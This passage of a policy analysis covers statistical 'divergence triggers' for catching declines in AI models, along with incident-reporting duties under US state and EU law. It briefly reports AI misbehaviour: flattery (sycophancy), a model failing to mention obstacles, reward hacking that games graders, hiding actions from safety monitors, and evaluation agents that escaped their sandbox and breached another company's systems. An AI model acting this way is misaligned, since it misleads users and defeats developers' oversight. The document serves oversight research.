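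The choice of outcome also depends on who makes it. Developers, like deployers, have a reason to choose easy measures. Anthropic employees helped define disempowerment for the Claude study, though the researchers published their classification prompts so that others can apply or challenge them. A government has a conflict of interest in deciding what counts as good political advice. Exam boards already decide what students should know, so they are a natural choice to set the outcome for tutoring. For companionship and politics, a panel that included users and critics could select several measures and publish the results without a threshold. Readers could then see a decline without accepting an official view of what makes a friendship or a vote good.

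### Starting with a few domains

Tutoring and programming are the best candidates for the first domain triggers, because exams and work records already exist and researchers have shown how to run the trials. A fall in exam marks would also be harder for a company to dismiss than a fall in a score given by another AI model. Starting with many domains would leave less money and fewer volunteers for each, and would produce more false alarms.

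One objection is that all other domains would go unmonitored. The gap would be systematic, because the domains easiest to measure are not those where the Claude study found the most potential for harm. It found almost none in software development and the most in relationships, which have no agreed outcome. Developers might also focus on the measured domains and neglect the others.

Scoring conversations could partly fill the gap. For each release, the developer could assign users at random to the new or old version, score a sample of conversations from every domain, and run a trial in any domain where the share of worrying conversations had jumped. Large providers have enough traffic for this. If the rate of severe reality distortion potential rose by a fifth from that in the Claude study, a sample of about 570,000 conversations on each version would have an 80% chance of revealing the increase.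 The two samples together would be smaller than the one Sharma and colleagues processed from a single week.

A regulator could also pick one extra domain at random each year and announce it only after the developer had finished training. This would give the developer a reason to attend to every domain, although a domain without an agreed outcome could still have only a published set of measures. Smaller developers may have too little traffic to score every domain, and would have to pool their results or rely on trials.

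## How many false alarms would many triggers raise?

Each domain a regulator adds brings more comparisons, and any comparison can raise an alarm by chance. Suppose a regulator chose 40 domains with five measures each, and a developer released a new version every month. The developer would make 40 × 5 × 12 = 2,400 comparisons a year. If each had a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, a year of harmless releases would produce about 120 false alarms.

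This count uses the standard two-sided test, which flags surprising improvements as well as declines. A rule that ignored improvements would raise about 60 false alarms. Requiring evidence of a decline larger than d lowers the number further. If d equals one standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the measurement), an unchanged outcome would set off the rule about 0.15% of the time, which amounts to about four false alarms a year. But a real decline would then have to be about 3.8 standard errors, instead of 2.8, to have an 80% chance of being caught.

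The stricter rule, which requires a report unless the data rule out a decline of d, would raise far more false alarms. Even with samples large enough to clear each harmless change 80% of the time, the developer would file 480 reports a year.

### The price of many comparisons

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm among m independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of α:

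1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

Eight tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 34% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and the 200 tests that each release needs in this example are almost certain to raise one.

Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. Each of the 2,400 tests would use a rate of about 0.002%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the year to 5% or less. The developer then needs more data to detect the same change. The number of people or conversations in each group is

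n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85. Bonferroni correction raises z₁ to 4.26 and (z₁ + z₂)² to 26.0, so each group must be about 3.3 times as large. If the developer kept the original sample size, the power would fall from 80% to 7%.

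The first few dozen tests account for most of this increase in sample size. A list of 120 comparisons would still need 2.4 times the original sample, so cutting the list from 2,400 to 120 reduces the data needed by only about a quarter.

*A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) calls this kind of control far too strict for a large and unknown number of tests. The usual alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the tests by p-value, which is the chance of seeing so large a difference if nothing had changed. It then finds the highest rank k for which

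p-value at rank k ≤ (k ÷ m) × target rate

and raises an alarm for that test and every test ranked before it. With 2,400 tests and a target of 10%, the 20th smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.083%.

The table covers a hypothetical case in which 60 of the 2,400 comparisons involve a real decline and an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of finding each one. In the last row, the developer uses new data to repeat every test that raised an alarm, and counts only changes in the same direction.

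| Rule | Real declines found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 48 | 117 |
| Bonferroni correction | 4 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 18 | 2 |
| 5%, then a second test on new data | 38 | 3 |

Repeating the tests works best here, partly because only 165 comparisons need new data, which adds about 7% to the total. The method suits scores taken from conversations, which a developer can collect again within days, but is poorly suited to exam marks, because a second reading would take another six months. Bonferroni correction is also a poor fit for exam marks, because the tutoring trial would need about 17,700 students instead of about 5,350.

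Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, prefers Bonferroni correction to false discovery control for product launches. He cites an estimate that around 70% of tested product changes have no real effect, and each false positive leads a team to launch something useless. Bonferroni correction also gives every measure a simple confidence interval, which a report needs to show how large a decline might be. An alarm from a divergence trigger, however, need only prompt someone to look more closely at first. Wasting 10% of investigations is tolerable, so false discovery control is better for deciding what to investigate, and the stricter Bonferroni correction can be kept for public accusations.

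The correction for false alarms has to cover all 2,400 comparisons, because any one of them could set off a divergence trigger. Schultzberg notes that a decision to abort an experiment needs correction across all metrics for the same reason. A decision to launch can need less. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) separates success metrics, which should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. If a launch requires one success and a pass on every guardrail, extra guardrails make a launch harder, so the company has to correct only for the number of success metrics.

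Checking results repeatedly as they arrive raises more false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of raising at least one. Sequential tests set a total false-alarm rate in advance and divide it among the checks. Running each of the five checks at about 1.6% keeps the total at 5%. Schultzberg points out that Bonferroni correction combines easily with this method, because each measure has its own share of the total rate and can be checked on its own schedule. A developer could, for instance, check conversation scores weekly and exam marks twice a year.

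### How much data does a rare harm need?

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. To detect a change in such a rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

A 25% increase would take the rate from about 0.077% to 0.096%. Detecting it with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would require about 370,000 conversations from each version. Roughly 285 of the old version's conversations would be severe, compared with 355 of the new version's, so the judgment would depend on a difference of about 70 conversations.

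More common signs need much smaller samples. The table gives the number of conversations needed in each group to detect a 25% rise, using rates from the same study.

| Sign | Starting rate | One test | One of 2,400 tests, with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 | 370,000 | 1.2 million |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 84,000 | 280,000 |
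| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in relationships and lifestyle | 8% | 3,200 | 10,600 |

Classifier errors raise these numbers. If half of the conversations labelled severe were mistakes, a true rise of 25% would increase the measured rate by only 12.5%, and the first figure would grow from 370,000 to 1.4 million. The formula also treats conversations as independent, but someone who returns every day with the same delusion produces many similar conversations, which contain less information than the same number from different people.

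The largest providers could collect even 1.4 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. A rise of a quarter would add 19,000 a day, and the two samples of 370,000 would take up less than 1% of one day's traffic. A company with 10,000 conversations a day would need 74 days to collect them. But with 10 million conversations in each group, a rise of only 5% would usually be statistically significant, so the threshold d would be needed to judge whether the difference matters.

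### Any one, an average, or two that agree?

With five measures in a domain, a developer could report when any one gets worse, when a weighted index of all five does, or when at least two do. The table compares these rules, assuming that the measures vary independently. A single uncorrected test would catch the large decline 80% of the time and each small decline 24% of the time.

| Rule | False alarm when nothing has changed | Large decline in one measure | Small decline in all five |
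|---|---|---|---|
| Any one, at 5% each | 23% | 84% | 75% |
| Any one, with Bonferroni correction | 5% | 61% | 39% |
| Equally weighted index | 5% | 24% | 80% |
| Any two, at 5% each | 2% | 15% | 35% |

An index is the best of these for detecting a model that has become slightly worse in every way, but it usually misses a large decline in one measure, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's failures to mention obstacles. The index's weights also determine how much an improvement in one measure can offset harm in another. Requiring two measures to agree produces few false alarms but misses the most real faults. It works better when a fault is likely to affect both measures, as when a sycophantic model scores worse on a sycophancy test and draws more complaints. Two scores from the same judge model can agree because the judge made the same mistake twice.

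*AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that run experiments on a recommender system, favours the index. Its agents weigh guardrails together, so a fall in one does not by itself block a change. They judge each experiment mainly by the guardrails of its own domain, plus a few stability measures common to all experiments. When an experiment crosses a threshold, they pass it to a person for review. Weighing guardrails together makes sense when gains and losses can be measured in the same unit, such as a platform's revenue. It makes less sense for a general-purpose model, because better code does not compensate someone who received dangerous medical advice. A separate test for each serious harm, with an index for minor ones, would prevent gains elsewhere from offsetting a serious harm.

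### How drug regulators search for side effects

Drug regulators already monitor many products for many possible harms. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency's database received nearly 1.8 million reports of suspected side effects, and the agency produced regular screening summaries for 2,799 active substances, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The side-effect reports come from doctors, patients and companies. There is no comparison group, and nobody knows how many people had the same side effect without reporting it.

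The screening therefore compares drugs with each other. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = share of a drug's reports that mention a harm ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention hearing loss, compared with 500 of the 100,000 reports for all other drugs. The PRR is 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 6.2. A common rule raises a signal when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, is at least 4. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* uses this rule and adds the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a fourth condition. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*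 gives a simpler rule that requires a confidence interval wholly above 1 and at least three or five reports.

Some researchers require several statistics to agree. *Data mining and analysis of adverse drug events of propofol* keeps a signal only if three statistics pass their thresholds. But all three use the same table of counts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If a news story prompts a surge of reports, all three will rise.

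The PRR compares shares of reports, so it cannot give the risk to a person who takes the drug. One drug can also mask another. If a new drug joins the example database with 4,000 reports, half of them about hearing loss, the background share rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. The first drug's PRR then falls from 4 to 0.8, although nothing about that drug has changed. The ratio also fails when a product gets worse in every way, because doubling every kind of complaint leaves each share the same. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) suggests also tracking the total number of reports, which would reveal such an overall increase.

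According to the same guideline, this kind of screening has found many side effects earlier than other methods, though not every type. The choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of statistic. The guideline recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports, because a higher ratio threshold could hide common harms that a drug makes only slightly more likely. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison across several databases in which no method was consistently best. Catching more real side effects often meant a larger share of false alarms.

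The agency has to sort through many alarms. In 2025 its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, 68% of them from database screening. They closed 74.4%, kept 8.2% under observation and sent 2.7% to the agency's safety committee. The rest were still open. The committee assessed 60 signals in 2025, including 27 from national regulators. It had finished with 39 by the end of the year, and 27 of those led to new product information or a wider review of the medicine. These figures don't cover side effects that the screening missed. Companies' own alerts added little. Between 2018 and 2025 companies sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one.

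Two of the agency's practices would transfer well to AI. It found that, in large databases, analysing groups such as age bands and countries separately catches more real side effects and raises fewer false alarms. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) similarly tested a PRR that compares a drug only with others in its therapeutic area. The AI equivalent is to compare health conversations with other health conversations. The agency also keeps a list of serious events that medicines often cause, and staff review these whatever the statistics show. A developer's list could include a model encouraging suicide or disabling its own monitoring, since the developer could not justify waiting for a third case of either.

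A ratio like the PRR can also show where a habit is concentrated. For "goblin" under the Nerdy personality, with 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses, it was

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The ratio of 78 is far above the drug regulators' threshold of 2. But it could not have shown the habit spreading, because it stays at 78 if the habit grows equally with and without the Nerdy prompt. Comparing model versions can detect that growth. The 175% rise that OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1 is a ratio of 2.75, which would have passed a threshold of 2, but the 52% rise in "gremlin" is a ratio of only 1.52 and would not have passed.

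### Matching the response to the evidence

Because most early alarms are false, a trigger should not have only one consequence. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real decline. Acting is worthwhile when

chance that the decline is real > F ÷ (F + M)

In the example with 60 real declines, 48 of the 165 uncorrected alarms are real, so an alarm has a 29% chance of being real. That justifies reading some conversations if missing a real decline is at least 2.5 times as bad as a wasted investigation. An alarm that passes a second test on new data has a 93% chance of being real, which would justify a public warning even if a false one did ten times as much damage as staying silent about a real decline.

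These chances depend on how common real declines are. If there were only six real declines, 4% of uncorrected alarms would be real, compared with 56% of alarms that survived the second test. The same evidence might then justify telling a regulator but not the public.

The table sets out four levels of response. It is an analytical proposal, and the conditions would need adjusting to each harm.

| Response | Condition | Main cost of a false alarm |
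|---|---|---|
| Log | Any test passes the 5% level | Almost none |
| Investigate | The alarm survives false discovery control, or concerns a listed event | Staff time |
| Notify a regulator | New data confirm a decline larger than d | Staff time at two organisations |
| Publish | A different kind of evidence agrees, or the developer has not fixed a confirmed decline by a set date | Public alarm, and less attention to later warnings |

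Developers should escalate signs of serious harm faster. If a new version might be encouraging suicide, people could die during a month's wait for a second sample, so the developer should notify the regulator while it investigates. A small rise in wordiness can wait for the next release. The harm from publishing too readily is already visible in drug safety, where access to public databases has led to a surge of published analyses. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes concerns that misread results have caused unjustified alarm and hidden real signals in noise.

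Nobody yet has good estimates of F, M or the number of real declines for AI models, so the initial thresholds will be partly guesswork. A log of every alarm, including those the developer closed, would show after a year or two what share were real. It would not show the misses, but an auditor could estimate those by planting known faults in a copy of the model, much as CHERRL plants biases in a judge.

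## Who would report, to whom, and under which law?

A developer can report a confirmed decline only if a regulator is ready to receive the report, and few developers will do so unless a law requires it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. None of these laws mentions proxies or outcomes, so whether a developer must report a divergence depends on how each law defines an incident.

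### The four incidents in state law

The three state laws share one definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
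- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The same four categories appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

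A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The flattering GPT-4o update would not have met this definition however many people it harmed, because flattery is none of these things and any harm came through many separate conversations. A fall in exam marks would not meet it either, for the same reasons.

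Only the fourth category requires no actual harm, so it is the most likely to cover a divergence. But it applies only when a model deceives its developer, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's failures to mention a missing file would mislead the user. A coding model that cheats on its tests arguably does deceive the developer, but a scoring script is not clearly part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and cheating on a programming exercise hardly demonstrates a greater risk of mass casualties. A model that had learned to hide dangerous actions from a safety monitor would come much closer to qualifying. The proxy would then be a falling number of alerts, and the outcome the true number of violations.

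An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow the fourth category is. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that state law arguably did not require a report. The incident caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth category could apply. It is unclear from public accounts whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available. Arnold and Llerena think the incident probably fell outside what the evaluation was designed to elicit. They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet because the damage was limited.

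There is a reasonable case against them on that last point, because the statutes list unsupervised cyberattacks as a form of catastrophic conduct and the agents had just carried one out. But all the conditions must be met. If lawyers can dispute whether a break-in with a named victim qualifies, a small average decline among millions of users is very unlikely to qualify.

The laws are also new. California's has a start date of 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version of New York's in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists its effective date as 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's governor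 signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027 and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

### The lower threshold in Europe

In the EU, harm to one person can be enough. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents, in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

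- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A mental health crisis that puts a chatbot user in hospital could therefore qualify, but the divergence behind it would not. Suppose that 30 of every million users have such a crisis with the old version of a chatbot and 40 with the new version. The extra ten are the divergence, but nobody can tell which ten of the forty they are. The provider might have to report all forty cases, or none if it finds no likely link to the chatbot in any of them. Either way, it would not have to report the comparison between versions, which is the best evidence that the update did harm.

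The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. It sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

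On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow the Code's ninth commitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under that commitment, providers should also report any patterns from their monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A measured divergence could reach the AI Office this way, but only as background to a report about an injury or another serious incident.

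The Code also requires monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, and watching public forums. None of these requires a holdout or a comparison with the previous release. A company that relied on complaints would have noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days but would probably never notice that students were learning less.

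### Could the Code's trigger points work during training?

The Code's provisions on "trigger points" are the closest it comes to a training-time rule. A developer that signs the Code must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points it chooses during a model's development and use. It can define these points by time, computing power used in training, stage of development, user access, or other criteria. It must describe and justify its choices in a safety framework, which it gives to the AI Office.

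A developer could link trigger points, which determine when to test, to a divergence trigger, which determines when to report, without any change to the Code. The developer's framework might commit it to comparing each important reward signal with a reference at every trigger point. If a signal diverged from its reference at two trigger points in a row, the developer would run a full evaluation and describe the result in its Model Report, the document about each model that the Code requires it to send to the AI Office.

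The Code lets the developer choose how far apart to space the checks, and that choice would matter a great deal. In the search-training run that Verma described, accuracy had already fallen by step 1000 and the run collapsed at step 1302. If accuracy was dropping steadily, checks every 250 steps could have flagged two consecutive falls before the collapse, but checks every 500 steps would have given only one warning. Checks only before and after the whole stage would have given no warning in time.

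A more serious limit is that the Code concerns systemic risks, of which it specifies four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reward hacking by a capable agent plainly bears on loss of control, because a model that games its graders may also game its overseers. Flattery might count as manipulation, but the Code's definition requires a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and nobody planned GPT-4o's flattery. A decline in tutoring quality would fall outside all four risks. The Code could therefore include a training-time trigger for cheating and concealment, but it would need new wording to cover most declines in everyday usefulness.

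State law offers a similar route, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that wrote a divergence trigger into its framework could break the law by ignoring the trigger. This legal risk makes the commitment more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the trigger out of the framework.

### High-risk systems and their postponed dates

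Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. High-risk systems include many used in education, hiring and credit. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on this duty leaves out general-purpose models because Article 55 covers them. But a product built on such a model can still be high-risk.

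The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not mention the reporting duty in Article 73, so that duty formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it has no clear set of systems to cover until the classification rules apply, so in practice it has probably been postponed too.

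Once the duty takes effect, it could cover a tutoring product that grades students. A general fall in exam marks would not be a serious incident, since poor teaching alone does not break any rule on fundamental rights, but a fall confined to girls or disabled students might count as one if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring performance throughout the product's life, which would be a natural place to declare a proxy and an outcome.

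Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone will supervise products built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, except in some sectors such as policing and finance, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. This would help with any future trigger because one authority could examine both OpenAI's training and ChatGPT's effects on users. The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

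### Designing a report for a decline

Extending these laws to cover divergences would require more than adding a fifth category of incident, because a divergence is a measured difference and may not involve a single event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and identified seven choices that shape a reporting system. The last column of the table is an analytical proposal for applying those choices to divergence triggers.

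| Dimension | Options | Choice for a divergence report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning from declines, with penalties only for failing to measure or report |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, governments and others | Providers report to one regulator; deployers may also report |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety |
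| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | A hazard during training; usually harm after release |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for a short list of measures |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, confidential for employees |
| Action after a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Publication of results and audit of the measurements |

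The first choice affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to describe what went wrong. A divergence trigger could avoid some of this conflict by fining companies for missing measurements but not for declines. The Commission has taken a step in this direction by stating that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, someone who had been harmed could still use a published report in a lawsuit, so reporting would still carry a legal risk for companies.

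Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. In aviation, one study estimated that official systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Schools and hospitals that deploy AI models could contribute in a similar way, since deployers often hold results that the provider never sees. Existing state laws let members of the public report incidents but do not require deployers to do so.

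In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues break a reporting system into six parts: the events it covers, the information in each report, who reports, when they report, who receives the information, and what penalties and protections apply. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. They argue that broad or ambiguous duties either discourage people from participating or flood the system with poor data.

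Most divergences would fall into their voluntary tier, because each affected person loses only a little. But severity per person is a poor guide, since a small loss across 500 million users can add up to more harm than a severe injury to one person. A divergence trigger is less ambiguous than most reporting duties, because the developer and regulator fix the measure and threshold beforehand. The number of reports still needs a limit, because a new state government office could not easily handle hundreds a year. In the earlier example, 2,400 comparisons a year and a second test on new data left 41 alarms per developer. Ten such developers would file about 410 reports a year, roughly a third of the 1,201 potential signals that the European Medicines Agency reviewed in 2025.

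### Reports after an event or on fixed dates?

Event-triggered reports can arrive quickly, but somebody must first decide that the event has happened. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. These starting points are hard to apply to a statistical decline. A measure might cross its threshold in the third week of an experiment and recover in the fourth, and a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its analyst finished checking the data.

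Periodic reports avoid this argument. Every three months, for example, a developer could submit a table with a row for each required comparison, giving the sample size, the difference between versions and the confidence interval. A regulator would also see results that crossed no threshold, and could tell from an empty row that the developer had not measured that difference. METR and other evaluation groups, cited by Arnold and Llerena, say that a fixed schedule also removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch.

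The main drawback of quarterly reporting is delay. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users lasted about three and a half days, so a quarterly report would have described a problem that was already over. For the most serious declines, a developer could send a short notice at once and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena suggest this arrangement for cases where writing a long report would interfere with fixing the fault.

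Existing laws already combine the two approaches, though only for catastrophic or systemic risks:

| Rule | Report goes to | First report of an incident | Regular reports | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The same | Anonymised yearly report from 2028, sent to state leaders |
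| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | The same | Redacted audit reports; anonymised yearly report from 2029, sent to state leaders |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Updated Model Reports, usually every six months for the most capable models | Summaries where they are needed to manage systemic risk |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their quarterly summaries would be the easiest place to add a table of comparisons, but a legislature would first have to widen the summaries' scope beyond catastrophic risk from internal use.

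### Why a duty to report can discourage measurement

A developer that never measures an outcome will never have a decline to report. Let q be the chance that a measurement reveals a decline, B the benefit to the developer of finding and fixing it, R the cost of having to report it, and c the cost of measuring. Measuring pays for the developer only if

q × (B − R) > c

Suppose a trial costs $1 million, has a 10% chance of revealing a decline, and would save the company $15 million if it did. Without a duty to report, the expected benefit is $1.5 million and the company runs the trial. If the company had to report a decline, and doing so would cost it $10 million in bad publicity and lost customers, the expected benefit would fall to $0.5 million. The company would then cancel the trial, and no one would learn from it whether there was a decline.

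State laws have a mild version of this weakness. Developers must send summaries of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. The laws partly compensate by requiring each large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses these risks, but they set no standard for how thorough the assessments must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on assessments and the law sets no minimum, companies will skip them or do them less rigorously.

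The minimum requirements for a divergence trigger would have to specify which outcomes to measure for each major release, the comparison group, and the smallest acceptable sample. Developers should also have to submit results even when those results show no decline.

A minimum also needs a penalty large enough to make companies comply. In the example, measuring leaves the company $0.5 million worse off, so the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed that amount. New York's law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, which would be enough only if the chance of being caught exceeded 50%. With the $3 million maximum for later violations, a chance of about 17% would be enough.

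Detecting violations is a weak point in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement there will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These sources are more likely to expose a scandal than a company's failure to run an experiment. The AI Office has stronger powers over the products it supervises. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep documents, and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company does not answer a formal request for information. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, that is nearly $7 million a day. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce existing duties, and none of those duties requires a company to measure a divergence.

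### Confidentiality and outside assessors

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Few companies qualify as large frontier developers, which need more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the anonymised yearly reports will probably either contain little information or make it easy to guess which company was involved. Confidentiality makes sense for reward weights, test questions and security flaws. It is much harder to justify for a statement that a release made health advice worse, because users need to know that.

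Secrecy can also keep information from other officials. New York's office may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The corresponding clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that such restrictions make reporting much less useful, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on what it receives.

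Outside assessors could examine confidential evidence without making all of it public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

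People with this kind of access could check whether a company made the required measurements and whether it fixed the thresholds before seeing the results, which are the two things outsiders find hardest to verify. The comparison with bank examiners is limited, however, because examiners work for the government under powers set out in law, while METR and the others are there because the companies agreed to have them. Those agreements could leave out divergence in everyday uses, and an evaluator that studies dangerous behaviour may have no expertise in exam marks or health outcomes.

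Illinois's audits will have a firmer legal basis. From 2028 the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. But the audit covers only compliance with the act, so an auditor would have no reason to examine a divergence unless the developer's framework mentioned it. A legislature could combine the two arrangements by requiring a minimum set of measurements and letting embedded assessors certify them to the regulator.

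### The industry case against wide duties

Technology companies have resisted even the narrow laws. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the industry group TechNet and others opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, though some may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Their case against a much wider reporting duty would be stronger. Each release would require many comparisons, most early alarms would be false, and published declines would invite lawsuits and bad press. Rivals that measured less carefully would look safer. Paperwork would also take money away from fixing faults.

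Companies could add that state requirements already differ. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, in which a developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours to report the same incident in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes an emerging common model, because the laws' definitions and thresholds are similar. Both descriptions are fair for catastrophic incidents. Divergence triggers would be harder to keep consistent, because each state could choose its own outcomes and thresholds, and a developer might have to run several versions of the same trial. A single federal list of measures could prevent this, because California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, and Illinois requires its agency to designate such rules.

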